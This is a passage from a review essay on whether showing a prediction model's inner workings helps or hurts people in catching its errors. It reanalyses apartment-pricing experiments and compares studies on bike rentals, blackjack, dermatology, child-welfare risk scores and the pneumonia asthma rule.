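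Surprise is another possible explanation, though the researchers do not discuss it. Leo expected $1.1 million and got $1.5 million, so he has a reason to look at the apartment again, while Maya does not because the model did exactly what she expected. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) provides some evidence that surprise affects attention. In its studies, people recorded their own choice before seeing an AI's suggestion. Their attention to the explanations depended on how surprising the explanations were, although that paper's researchers had assumed that people would look at them all with equal care. That finding concerns attention to explanations, though, and Leo would have to look again at the facts of the case.

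### Experiment 4

Participants in Experiment 4 did not make a guess first, so a guess could no longer act as an anchor or set up a surprise. Half of the people in the transparent and black-box groups saw the outlier message with the two unusual apartments. The red text warned them about the layout and included an instruction: "Please take the unusual configuration of this apartment into consideration when making predictions."

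The table shows the average estimates.

| | One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | One bedroom, three bathrooms, 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction, as shown | $1,500,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Transparent, no message | $1,430,000 | $1,030,000 |
| Black box, no message | $1,320,000 | $920,000 |
| Transparent, with message | $1,270,000 | $890,000 |
| Black box, with message | $1,270,000 | $840,000 |

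Without the message, people who saw the coefficients valued each apartment about $110,000 higher than people who did not (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001). The harm from transparency therefore does not depend on having guessed the model's prediction. This result, the clearest of the experiment, repeats the finding of Experiments 1 and 2 with new participants and a new apartment.

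The guess may still have added to the harm in the earlier experiments. In Experiment 1, the gap between the same two presentations of the two-feature model was $120,000 for apartment 12, which is $10,000 more than in Experiment 4. But if estimates varied about as much in both experiments, that $10,000 difference has a standard error of around $40,000, so the guess could have contributed anywhere from none to most of the gap in Experiment 1.

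Experiment 4 did not remove every anchor, because everyone saw the model's inflated price on the screen. The estimates of people who saw the message suggest that this price strongly influenced them. The formula would value the two apartments at $816,000 and $440,000 if each had one bathroom. If those figures roughly reflect what the apartments were worth, people who saw the message corrected only 32 to 39 percent of the model's overpricing. They had just read that the layout was unusual, so failing to notice it can't explain most of the remaining error. They may have stayed close to the model's price, or not known how much to subtract.

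The message lowered estimates overall (t(791) = −4.72 for the larger apartment and t(795) = −5.00 for the smaller one). Average estimates were $160,000 and $140,000 lower with the message among people who saw the coefficients, and $50,000 and $80,000 lower among people with a black box. If the black-box group had mostly noticed the layout already, a message that only pointed it out should have changed their estimates little. Either many of them had missed it too, or the message did more than direct their attention.

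### Did the message shrink the gap?

With the message, the transparent and black-box groups no longer differed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.996 for the larger apartment and p = 0.101 for the smaller one). Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the transparent model's disadvantage disappeared, and they take this as support for information overload.

However, a significant gap in one pair of groups and a non-significant gap in another do not prove that the gaps differ. Suppose both gaps have a standard error of $30,000. A gap of $61,000 would be significant and a gap of $55,000 would not, although the two are nearly the same. To find out whether the message changed the effect of transparency, researchers have to test the difference between the gaps, which is the interaction between transparency and the message.

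The paper reports no such test. The team's preregistered hypotheses compared the groups separately with and without the message, and the appendix has interaction tables only for Experiments 1 to 3. The team had also predicted that the transparent and black-box groups would differ even with the message, so the result that best supports overload went against a registered hypothesis.

The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test. Dividing a gap by its t-value gives its standard error. For the 726-square-foot apartment, this is $110,000 / 3.65, or about $30,000. The gap with the message is too close to zero for the same calculation, but the groups were about the same size, so its standard error should be similar. Then

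change in the gap = $110,000 − $0 = $110,000
standard error of the change ≈ √($30,000² + $30,000²) ≈ $43,000

The change is about 2.6 standard errors. If the message had no effect on the gap, chance would produce a change at least this large about once in a hundred experiments.

For the 350-square-foot apartment, the gap fell from $110,000 to $50,000. That $60,000 drop is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in six. The 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from roughly −$10,000 to $110,000, so the data are compatible with the message having removed the whole gap or none of it.

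The average change across the two apartments is $85,000. The same people priced both, so the precision of this average depends on how strongly their two estimates are correlated. If the correlation is between zero and one, the average change is between about 2 and 2.8 standard errors. The message probably shrank the gap, but the evidence is much weaker than the contrast between p < 0.001 and p = 0.996 suggests, and it comes largely from one apartment. An exact test would require the individual answers, which are in the data that Goldstein and colleagues published.

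### Convinced rather than distracted

Even if the message did shrink the gap, people may have already noticed the layout but found the model's price more convincing because they could see the coefficients. Maya might see at once that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is strange, but accept the price of about $1.5 million because she can see exactly how the formula arrives at it. A red message telling her to take the unusual layout into account would then give her a reason to doubt the calculation. Her estimate would fall, just as it would if she had overlooked the layout and the message had pointed it out.

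The instruction in the message makes these explanations especially hard to tell apart. People may have lowered their estimates because they thought the researchers wanted them to. If so, those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't could have ended up at similar prices, regardless of what caused the earlier difference between their estimates. A message that stated only the number of bedrooms and bathrooms would have been a better test of attention.

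Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) found evidence for persuasion in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. In their online experiment, 200 people sorted items into price classes with an AI's help, and some of them saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers called it a "positive consultation" when someone gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one, and a "negative consultation" when someone gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

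Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had two opposing effects on negative consultations. Greater perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer of them. But it was also linked to more trust in the AI's competence and a feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were linked to more negative consultations. The researchers found no comparable effects on positive consultations. An explanation can therefore help people examine a recommendation and still make them more willing to accept a bad one.

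This evidence has limits. Matschak and colleagues varied whether people saw explanations, but they measured trust and feelings of responsibility without varying them, so people who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways that led them to accept its mistakes. The explanations also only approximated how an AI had reached one recommendation, whereas the apartment coefficients were the complete model. In the apartment experiments, the direct evidence for persuasion is the slightly higher confidence in CLEAR-2 on ordinary apartments in Experiment 1, and Experiment 2 did not clearly replicate this result.

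### Taught what a bathroom is worth

The coefficients may also have changed what people believed about the housing market. In Experiment 1, the instructions for CLEAR-2 included the sentence "Each bathroom is worth $350,000." This was meant to describe the model, but a participant who knows little about Manhattan could easily take it as a fact about prices. She might then value apartment 12 highly because she noticed its three bathrooms.

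In the pilot for Experiment 3, people in CLEAR-2 began to price apartments like the model before they saw its predictions, which fits this explanation well. The main part of Experiment 3, where the coefficients had no detectable effect on corrections, also fits. People there had priced all the apartments themselves before they learned how much the model added for a bathroom, and they could see those prices when they made their final estimates. The outlier message could have worked by making people doubt that $350,000 was the right amount for a third bathroom in a small apartment.

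A comparison from the first two experiments fits persuasion and this kind of learning better than distraction. If the number of figures on the screen distracts people, eight coefficients should do more harm than two. The table shows how much higher the average estimate for apartment 12 was when people could see the coefficients.

| | Two coefficients | Eight coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | $120,000 | $130,000 |
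| Experiment 2 (prices divided by ten) | $14,000 | $14,000 |

Goldstein and colleagues point to the poor results of CLEAR-8 on ordinary apartments as a sign of information overload. Overload is also supposed to hide the unusual apartment's layout, but people did about as badly on that apartment with two coefficients as with eight. The explanations based on persuasion and learning don't have this problem, because both depend mainly on the price of a bathroom, which was $350,000 in both formulas.

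Distraction could still be part of the explanation. Two coefficients might be enough to draw people's eyes away from the bedrooms, and people who see eight might ignore most of them. What a display emphasizes may also matter more than how much it contains. In the two-feature conditions, arrows ran to the model only from bathrooms and floor area, so nothing on the screen drew attention to the number of bedrooms. In Experiment 1, people with this display gave higher estimates for apartment 12 than people with the eight-feature display, whether or not they saw coefficients. This could be because their attention followed the arrows, but they may also have had other reasons to treat the two models differently.

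The apartment experiments cannot settle which explanation is right because they did not measure attention. The researchers acknowledge that their overload hypothesis rests on an assumption about how people take in information, and they recommend interviews, thinking aloud and other ways of following people's reasoning. A simple test would be to ask participants afterwards how many bedrooms the last apartment had. If coefficients distract people, those who saw them should remember less. Another test would be to add irrelevant numbers to the black-box display. These should do about as much harm as the coefficients if the cause is distraction, but little or no harm if it is persuasion or learning.

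### Where people look

Eye-tracking studies measure attention more directly. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) recorded where people looked while they worked on nurses' shift plans with advice from an AI. The researchers divided the screen into three areas: the AI's advice with any explanations, the rule violations, and the shift plan. Participants used one version with explanations and one without, so the researchers could compare each person's gaze between them.

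When the nurse-scheduling AI explained its advice, people looked more at the advice and less intensely at the shift plan. The same pattern should appear with the apartments if a display that explains the model distracts people from the case. The nurse-scheduling researchers, however, suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by hand. Checking less saves time when the advice is good, but it also makes people less likely to find a mistake.

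The shift in gaze doesn't rule out persuasion either. People may accept bad advice because they have looked away from the plan, or they may stop looking at the plan because the explanation has already convinced them. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know whether people looked at the relevant fact before they made up their minds. Someone who looks back and forth between one bedroom and three bathrooms and still accepts a prediction of $1.5 million was probably not distracted.

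Even then, eye movements are hard to interpret. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared people who made decisions with and without AI advice. Advice raised their confidence. When the advice was correct, people reported lower mental load and their gaze was more efficient. But the relationship between eye movements and people's reported state of mind varied across advice conditions, so the same gaze pattern may mean different things depending on the advice. In the apartment task, a quick glance at the bedrooms might mean that a participant spotted the problem immediately or that she barely looked.

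*When recommendations are explainable* (2026) shows how an experiment can test the role of attention. It compared explanations of a single recommendation, of the whole recommender system, and of both, each as text with or without illustrations. A control group saw no explanation. The researchers tracked participants' eyes and analyzed whether visual attention accounted for the effects on understanding, trust and attitudes. The same approach would suit the apartment task, where researchers could track attention to the bedrooms and bathrooms and analyze whether it accounts for the final estimate.

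### How hard explanations are to read

Researchers have done more work on mental load, which is the effort that an explanation demands. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to make it countable. They worked with generalized additive models, which are like linear models except that a feature can have a curve instead of a single coefficient. A reader of such a curve tends to break it into "visual chunks" wherever it changes direction, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. The estimated load of a whole display is proportional to

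N + αL + βB

where N is the number of chunks in all the curves, L is the number of straight-line graphs, and B is the number of features shown as a simple bar. The weights α and β reflect how hard a straight line or a bar is to read compared with one chunk of a curve. The team estimated them from the time that people needed to read and memorize the displays.

The method then simplifies a model by smoothing some curves, replacing others with bars, and dropping features that matter little. A study with 398 people compared the simplified models with ordinary additive models and sparse linear models. Abdul and colleagues report that their method can reduce load without reducing accuracy, or increase accuracy without adding load. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, the study also tested how well people remembered the explanations and applied them to new cases.

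A later study, *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), supports counting changes of direction. Its 57 participants rated how demanding they found such curves, with 144 plots in all. The number of peaks and dips alone explained 86.4 percent of the variance in the ratings.

These measures describe how much work it takes to read an explanation. They don't cover what the reader misses elsewhere on the screen, and the COGAM formula doesn't count the facts about the case. By a similar count, the two-coefficient apartment display would have a quarter of the load of the eight-coefficient one, yet it raised estimates for apartment 12 by almost as much. Either this kind of load was not the main cause of the harm, or even a very small load is enough to cause it.

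It is also unclear whether explanations generally make decisions more demanding. In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) measured mental load, performance and time for 271 prospective physicians who judged chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients using different kinds of explanation. Their mental load depended on the kind of explanation they saw. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, reviews this research and finds mixed results. In one experiment it reviews, people with explanations reported no more load than people who saw only the AI's output.

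Some explanations even seem to reduce mental load. *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a summary by the CG3HCI research group at the University of Cagliari, describes an experiment with counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different for the AI to give another answer. Participants found these explanations harder to understand, but when the AI was right, the explanations reduced mental load and made people rely on it more. Explanations that listed important features did not improve accuracy. A decision can thus feel easier even when the explanation is difficult, perhaps because people leave more of the decision to the AI.

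Goldstein and colleagues said explicitly that they did not mean strain on working memory, so none of this contradicts them. For the same reason, most research on mental load cannot confirm their explanation. A participant who never noticed that apartment 12 has only one bedroom would have no reason to rate the task as difficult.

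## Other models, other users and other kinds of mistake

By late 2026, no outside team appears to have repeated the apartment experiments or published a reanalysis of them, although Goldstein and colleagues put their data and code online. The closest thing to a replication is their own Experiment 2, which used new participants but the same apartments. We therefore have to judge how far the result extends from studies that differ from the apartment experiments in several ways at once.

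In one of the closest studies, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for rental bikes with help from either a transparent model or a black box. The transparent model came with plots showing how each feature affected the prediction. People's average error did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.090), and transparency accounted for only about 1 percent of the variance. This resembles the result for ordinary apartments, where errors also depended little on how the model was presented. But an average over all predictions can hide larger errors in the few cases where the model predicts badly, so the study does not test the more surprising apartment result.

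The bike-demand study suggests that people who look at the plots may learn how the features relate to demand and then predict better even without seeing the model's output. The same kind of learning may have worsened people's judgments in the apartment experiments, where they learned from the formula that every bathroom adds $350,000.

### Bike rentals with errors built in

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave people a bad model. The 42 participants, who all made decisions in their jobs, predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, from 0 to 1,000. They knew the temperature, wind speed, time of day and similar facts. The model was additive, with a visible curve for each feature. The researchers trained it on only part of the data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130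 and gave some of the curves implausible shapes. For example, the model predicted more rentals at high wind speeds.

Participants knew from the start that the model was imperfect. They first practiced on 16 cases, where they could see the model's prediction and curves, and saw the true number after each answer. The model was accurate in eight of these and badly wrong in the other eight. While practicing, one group could ask a chatbot about the model, and the other could consult a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants then predicted new cases without feedback or help, for a bonus of up to £8. The session took 74 minutes on average.

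On the new cases, the model's predictions were off by 120.6 rentals on average and the participants' by 99.3, which is about 18 percent less. In the apartment experiments, people with a model were less accurate than the model itself on ordinary apartments.

The bike-rental task gave people much better conditions for overriding a model. Participants had a warning, practice with feedback and a reason to care about accuracy, and most people know that strong wind discourages cycling. Errors were also very common, so a general readiness to override did less harm than it would if nine in ten predictions were good.

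Participants also answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it was most wrong. They got about 48 percent of the first set and 33 percent of the second set right. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from n options, the expected score is

k + (1 − k)/n

Allowing for guessing, with five options per question in the first set and six in the second, the scores correspond to knowing about 35 percent of the answers about the model's behavior and 20 percent of the answers about its errors. Participants improved on the model while knowing rather little about where it failed. They may have relied mostly on common sense about cycling, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot separate from what people learned about the model.

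The chatbot made no detectable difference. The average error was 100.7 rentals with it and 97.9 with the fixed list. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger sample to change this much, but their statistics are compatible with the chatbot changing the error by anything from a reduction of about 10 rentals to an increase of 15. That range is wide, since the total improvement over the model was only 21 rentals.

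This study doesn't test whether transparency causes the harm seen in the apartment experiments, because all participants saw the same transparent model. People given a black-box model and the same feedback might have done as well or better. The researchers plan to add a black-box group and use a more realistic share of errors.

### Correcting what a model has misread

A display can also show what a model has detected in a case, rather than how much weight it gives to each feature. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested neural networks that first detect "concepts", features that people have names for, and then base their predictions on them. A network that examines skin, for example, reports whether it has detected a plaque or scales before it reports whether the growth is malignant. A user who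 disagrees can change a concept with a slider and see whether the prediction changes.

In one experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. In 14 of the games, a model suggested a move based on a picture of the cards. Half of the participants used a model that had picked the best move in 98.9 percent of test cases, and the other half used one that had done so in 81.3 percent. The researchers trained the weaker model on cards with a different design for the aces and sevens, so that it would misread ordinary ones. The table shows how often people chose the best move with three of the four displays. The fourth added a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the model.

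| Display | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggestion and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts that people could change: those who changed none | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts that people could change: those who changed some | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved people's choices (one-tailed p = 0.042). People who had the inaccurate model did 3.3 percentage points better with the concepts than without them, although they should have done worse if the apartment result held here. The gain was larger with the accurate model, at 6.4 points, so there is no sign that the concepts helped mainly by exposing errors. With about 13 people in each group, the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

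People did notice misread cards. The researchers classed 83 of the changes to concepts as attempts to correct an error, and 72 of these involved the inaccurate model. Among people who could change that model's concepts, those who did chose better moves than those who did not. But people decided whether to make changes, and better players may have been more likely to make them. With both models combined, the advantage of people who changed concepts was not statistically significant (p = 0.195).

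A misread card is a wrong input, and the concept display shows it next to the picture of the cards. If the display gives a total of 14 for a picture of a king and a seven, users can spot the error by adding up the cards. Participants in the apartment experiments had no such mismatch to find.

The other experiment involved 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs and decided whether they showed a melanoma or a harmless growth called a seborrheic keratosis. All of them saw the model's concepts and could change them, so we don't know how they would have done without the concepts. The model was right about seven of the ten photographs. The doctors agreed with its first prediction in 93 of their 120 judgments and were right in 94. If they chose between only these two diagnoses, they must have accepted about 75 of the model's 84 correct predictions and 18 of its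 36 wrong ones. That is a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.2, which means they could tell correct predictions from wrong ones fairly well but still accepted about half of the wrong ones.

Furby and colleagues argue that changing concepts helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. Doctors agreed with the model's first prediction in 65.6 percent of the cases where they changed a concept and 81.8 percent of the others. The lower figure is closer to the model's accuracy of 70 percent. But doctors probably changed concepts when they already doubted the prediction. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy is also weak evidence of good judgment. A doctor who accepted seven of the ten predictions at random would match the model's accuracy exactly but still accept about two of its three mistakes.

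### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. When the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. For a time, a technical fault caused some database queries to wrongly return zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

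De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and corrected versions. The decisions matched the corrected scores, which the workers had never seen, more closely than the incorrect scores they had been shown.

The workers were especially good at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. When the correct score would have triggered the approval rule, they investigated about equally often regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

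They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases the tool flagged for approval, and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding these scores.

Social workers' findings from their visits suggest that many of the overrides were justified. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Cases that nobody investigated can't be checked this way.

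The decisions of a worker who ignored the tool would also have matched the correct scores better than the false ones, because the correct scores reflect the family's real history. But the workers did not ignore it. Among cases whose correct score called for approval, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after the tool arrived. The data do not show whether they recognized particular scores as wrong or gave more weight to something alarming they had heard on the phone.

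Either way, they had information besides the score. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which held hundreds of items about the people involved, including the correct history where the tool had wrongly received zeros. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The tool displayed only the score, without its inputs or any explanation.

Seeing the model's coefficients would not have helped these workers notice the fault, because the coefficients would have looked the same with and without it. Seeing the tool's inputs could have helped more. If the tool had shown "earlier reports: 0", the mistake would have been obvious to a worker who had just read about four earlier reports.

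De-Arteaga and colleagues considered adding such information but were unsure whether it would help. It might have exposed the fault, but workers might also have trusted the neat summary, stopped opening the original records and so missed more high-risk families. The apartment experiments raise the same concern about distraction.

The call workers' situation was most like Experiment 3, in which people priced each apartment before they saw the model and visible coefficients did no detectable harm. In both settings, people could form a judgment independently of the model. The comparison is only suggestive, because the county never tried a transparent version of its tool and the study was retrospective.

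### Checking the model before anyone uses it

Supporters of transparent models can reasonably reply to the apartment result that transparency may be most useful before a model is released. At that stage, an expert can read the whole model, find a fault that would affect many predictions and fix it for everyone. Later users would then have fewer wrong predictions to catch.

The best-known example comes from a large American research project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. In one set of patients, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, they gave the patient who died the higher risk 86 percent of the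 time. The figure was 77 percent for logistic regression, a simple model with one coefficient per feature.

Another method used in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit could have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

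An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this mistake. The patients in the test data had received the same care, so a model that gave people with asthma a low risk would score better. Someone had to see the rule and know enough medicine to recognize that it was wrong.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually intensive care, which could lead a network to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. It had also associated asthma with lower risk, but they could correct this by changing a negative coefficient to zero or a positive number.

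Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was at least as accurate as the black-box methods they compared it with. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of this work, says that the old neural network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody noticed them in the 1990s because the rule-based method produced no rules about them.

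The researchers also found a problem with the data by reading the model. The graph for heart rate had such an odd shape that they checked the records and found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

Goldstein and colleagues did something similar when they found their badly priced apartments by looking at the coefficient for bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients made participants worse at correcting a price, but it helped the researchers find the fault behind it. Anyone with the formula can see that turning a closet into a bathroom would raise the predicted price by $350,000 without adding a square foot, and that an apartment with ten bathrooms in 726 square feet would be priced at almost $4 million.

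The researchers were looking for a flaw and could invent any apartment, while participants saw one apartment at a time and had to name a price. A reviewer can also invent cases for a black box, if she is able to enter them, and an apartment with ten bathrooms would expose the fault there too. But she would have to guess what to try, and the 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs that might interact badly. A readable model gives her a better idea of where to start.

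In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe such a review. They built an editor that lets users redraw the curves of additive models. A physician on the team used it on a model, trained on data from 26,564 patients, that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The predicted risk dropped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that this reflected doctors waiting to see whether fever medicine would work, and flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate those children's risk. The physician also removed a peak at about 96°F that had no physiological explanation.

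The quality of such edits depends on the beliefs behind them, and an expert can mistakenly remove a strange pattern that is real. Wang and colleagues did not show that the edited model led to better treatment. Their editing tool shows how each change affects the model's accuracy, overall and for particular groups of patients. This guards against some harmful edits, but it could mislead someone fixing a fault like the asthma rule, because removing a pattern that holds in the data tends to make the model look less accurate.

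The asthma case is also a single success story, without a comparison group. It shows that people can find a serious fault by reading a model, but not how often they do. A model's size also limits how much of it people can check. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions had almost 4,000 features, so they looked at its predictions for three patients instead of trying to go through the whole model.

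### What data scientists missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well professionals find faults in a whole model in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model with visible curves, and five had a black box with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The data scientists could explore the data and the model freely before answering questions.

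The researchers planted faults in the data. For a tenth of the high earners, for example, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, so that the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age. They asked participants a question about each fault, and counted the fault as found if the answer showed any confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
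| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to work out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours split into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The first two problems call for general caution about data. The other four are specific faults that someone could find by examining a feature. The data scientists found them in only 11 of 44 chances, even though the questions pointed to the right features. They still rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at an average of 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the jump at age 38, could not explain it, and accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it".

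The team then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw scrambled explanations, which paired the names of the least important features with the largest effects. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it, and few voiced suspicion. Over the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model favorably for deployment.

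These results weaken the reply considerably. A reviewer who can read a model won't necessarily examine it critically, and some people treated the graphs as a reason to stop looking. Something similar may have happened in the apartment experiments, where seeing the coefficients may have made a bad price prediction more convincing.

But the test was also harder than a real review in one respect, because most of the data scientists hardly knew the dataset, whereas the people who objected to the asthma rule knew what asthma does to a patient with pneumonia. In the survey, people with more experience in machine learning read the graphs more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Those who used the additive model read their graphs better than those who used SHAP. When the explanations were scrambled, they had less confidence in the model. The study had no group without any explanation,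 so it can't show whether the tools made people worse at finding faults.

A review before use also does not need every reviewer to succeed. If five reviewers each independently have a 4 in 11 chance of noticing the false ages, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (7/11)⁵, or about 90 percent. For the employer with three names, the corresponding chance is only 38 percent. A reviewer who notices a fault still has to persuade the others, and reviewers with similar training may all overlook the same thing. Still, if one reviewer notices a fault, the model can be corrected for all later cases, while a user who catches a single bad price leaves the fault in place for the next user.

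### Sorting the evidence by user, error and time

The table puts these studies next to the apartment experiments.

| Study | Users | Kind of error | Time and preparation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Laypeople | Formula fails for an odd combination of features | One price at a time, no large mistakes of this kind in training | Coefficients reduced corrections in three of four experiments |
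| Kruschel and colleagues | People who make decisions at work | Implausible curves | 74 minutes, with a warning and feedback | People beat a poor transparent model; no black-box group |
| Furby and colleagues, blackjack | Mostly university staff and students | Misread cards | 14 games with suggestions | Concepts helped somewhat with both models |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Trained call workers | Wrong inputs | Real cases, with access to full records | Workers often overrode false scores without any explanation |
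| Caruana and colleagues | Medical researchers | Misleading pattern in the data | Review before use | They found several faults; no comparison group |
| Kaur and colleagues | Data scientists | Planted data faults | One session with an unfamiliar dataset | They missed most of the specific faults |

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than knowledge of models. The call workers and the medical researchers could compare what they saw with what they knew about families or patients. The data scientists understood machine learning but knew little about the data, and they missed a lot. But expertise in the subject is not enough, since the dermatologists apparently accepted about half of their model's mistakes.

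The kind of error determines which display could help. People can catch a wrong input if they see it next to the original record or picture, and coefficients help little with that. Coefficients reveal when a formula treats a feature implausibly, but mainly to someone looking at the whole formula. Participants in the apartment study faced the least favorable combination, because their model's inputs were correct and the fault showed only when they compared two ordinary-looking numbers.

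The effect of time is the hardest to judge, because the people who had the most time usually also had the most knowledge or the most specific instructions to look for faults. No study here gave some experts a transparent version of a flawed model and others a black-box version, let them test it for several hours before use, and counted the faults they found. That experiment would show directly whether the pneumonia researchers' success was typical.

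## Ways of presenting a model that may help people catch its mistakes

Goldstein and colleagues suggested three ways to present a model: warn users about unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and hide the model's internals until users ask to see them. Experiment 4 tested a warning, but the researchers chose the unusual apartments themselves and wrote the message by hand. They left the other two ideas for later research. Other researchers have tried versions of all three, mostly with AI advice that users could not read as a formula.

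### How a program could flag an unusual apartment

A working system has to find unusual cases by itself. Goldstein and colleagues propose training a second model to estimate only how closely an apartment resembles earlier ones, not its price.

Checking each feature separately would miss apartment 12, the one-bedroom with three bathrooms, because only the combination is unusual. A simple way to check the combination is to divide bathrooms by bedrooms and count how many past sales had a ratio at least as high. The ratio is 1 for an ordinary one-bedroom apartment, 2 for apartment 11 and 3 for apartment 12.

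Suppose a company has records of 1,000 sales and counts a prediction as bad if it was more than 50 percent too high (these numbers are invented).

| Bathrooms per bedroom | Past sales | Bad predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 900 | 9 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 70 | 7 |
| Exactly 2 | 25 | 15 |
| More than 2 | 5 | 5 |

At most five of the 1,000 apartments had a ratio as high as apartment 12's, and 30 had one as high as apartment 11's. A program that flags the highest 1 percent of ratios would flag apartment 12 but not apartment 11. Including apartment 11 would require a looser cutoff, which would also cause more false alarms.

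| Cutoff | Apartments flagged | Bad predictions caught | Bad predictions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 5 | 5 | 31 | 0 |
| Highest 5% | 30 | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Highest 10% | 100 | 27 | 9 | 73 |

Moving the cutoff from 1 to 5 percent catches 15 more bad predictions and adds ten false alarms. Moving it from 5 to 10 percent catches only seven more and adds 63 false alarms, or nine for each extra catch. The second change is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a bad prediction is more than nine times the harm of a false alarm. The remaining nine bad predictions don't involve bathrooms, so no sensible cutoff on this ratio will catch them.

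A company that knows this much about its model's errors should usually fix the model, for example by adding the ratio as a feature. A warning makes more sense when there is too little data to fix the model. Five sales are enough to suggest that the model fails for apartments like number 12, but not enough to work out a reliable correction.

A warning could also help with faults that nobody has thought of, but the program would have to compare all the features with the training data at once instead of relying on one ratio chosen in advance. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports that existing detectors of this kind were highly accurate at telling familiar from unfamiliar sets of images, sound recordings and motion data. Picking out one odd apartment from the same market as all the others is probably harder.

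*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a system that hands unfamiliar cases to a person to decide. The designer can adjust how unfamiliar a case must be before the system hands it over, because the algorithm may still do better than the person on cases that differ only a little from its training data.

The apartment results give some support to hiding predictions that the system flags as likely mistakes. People without a model priced apartment 11 more accurately than people who had seen the model's inflated price, so hiding that price might work better than showing it with a warning. On ordinary apartments, however, people without a model missed the sale price by about $94,000 more on average than people with one, so each false alarm that hid a good prediction would add roughly that much error.

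### What people do with a warning

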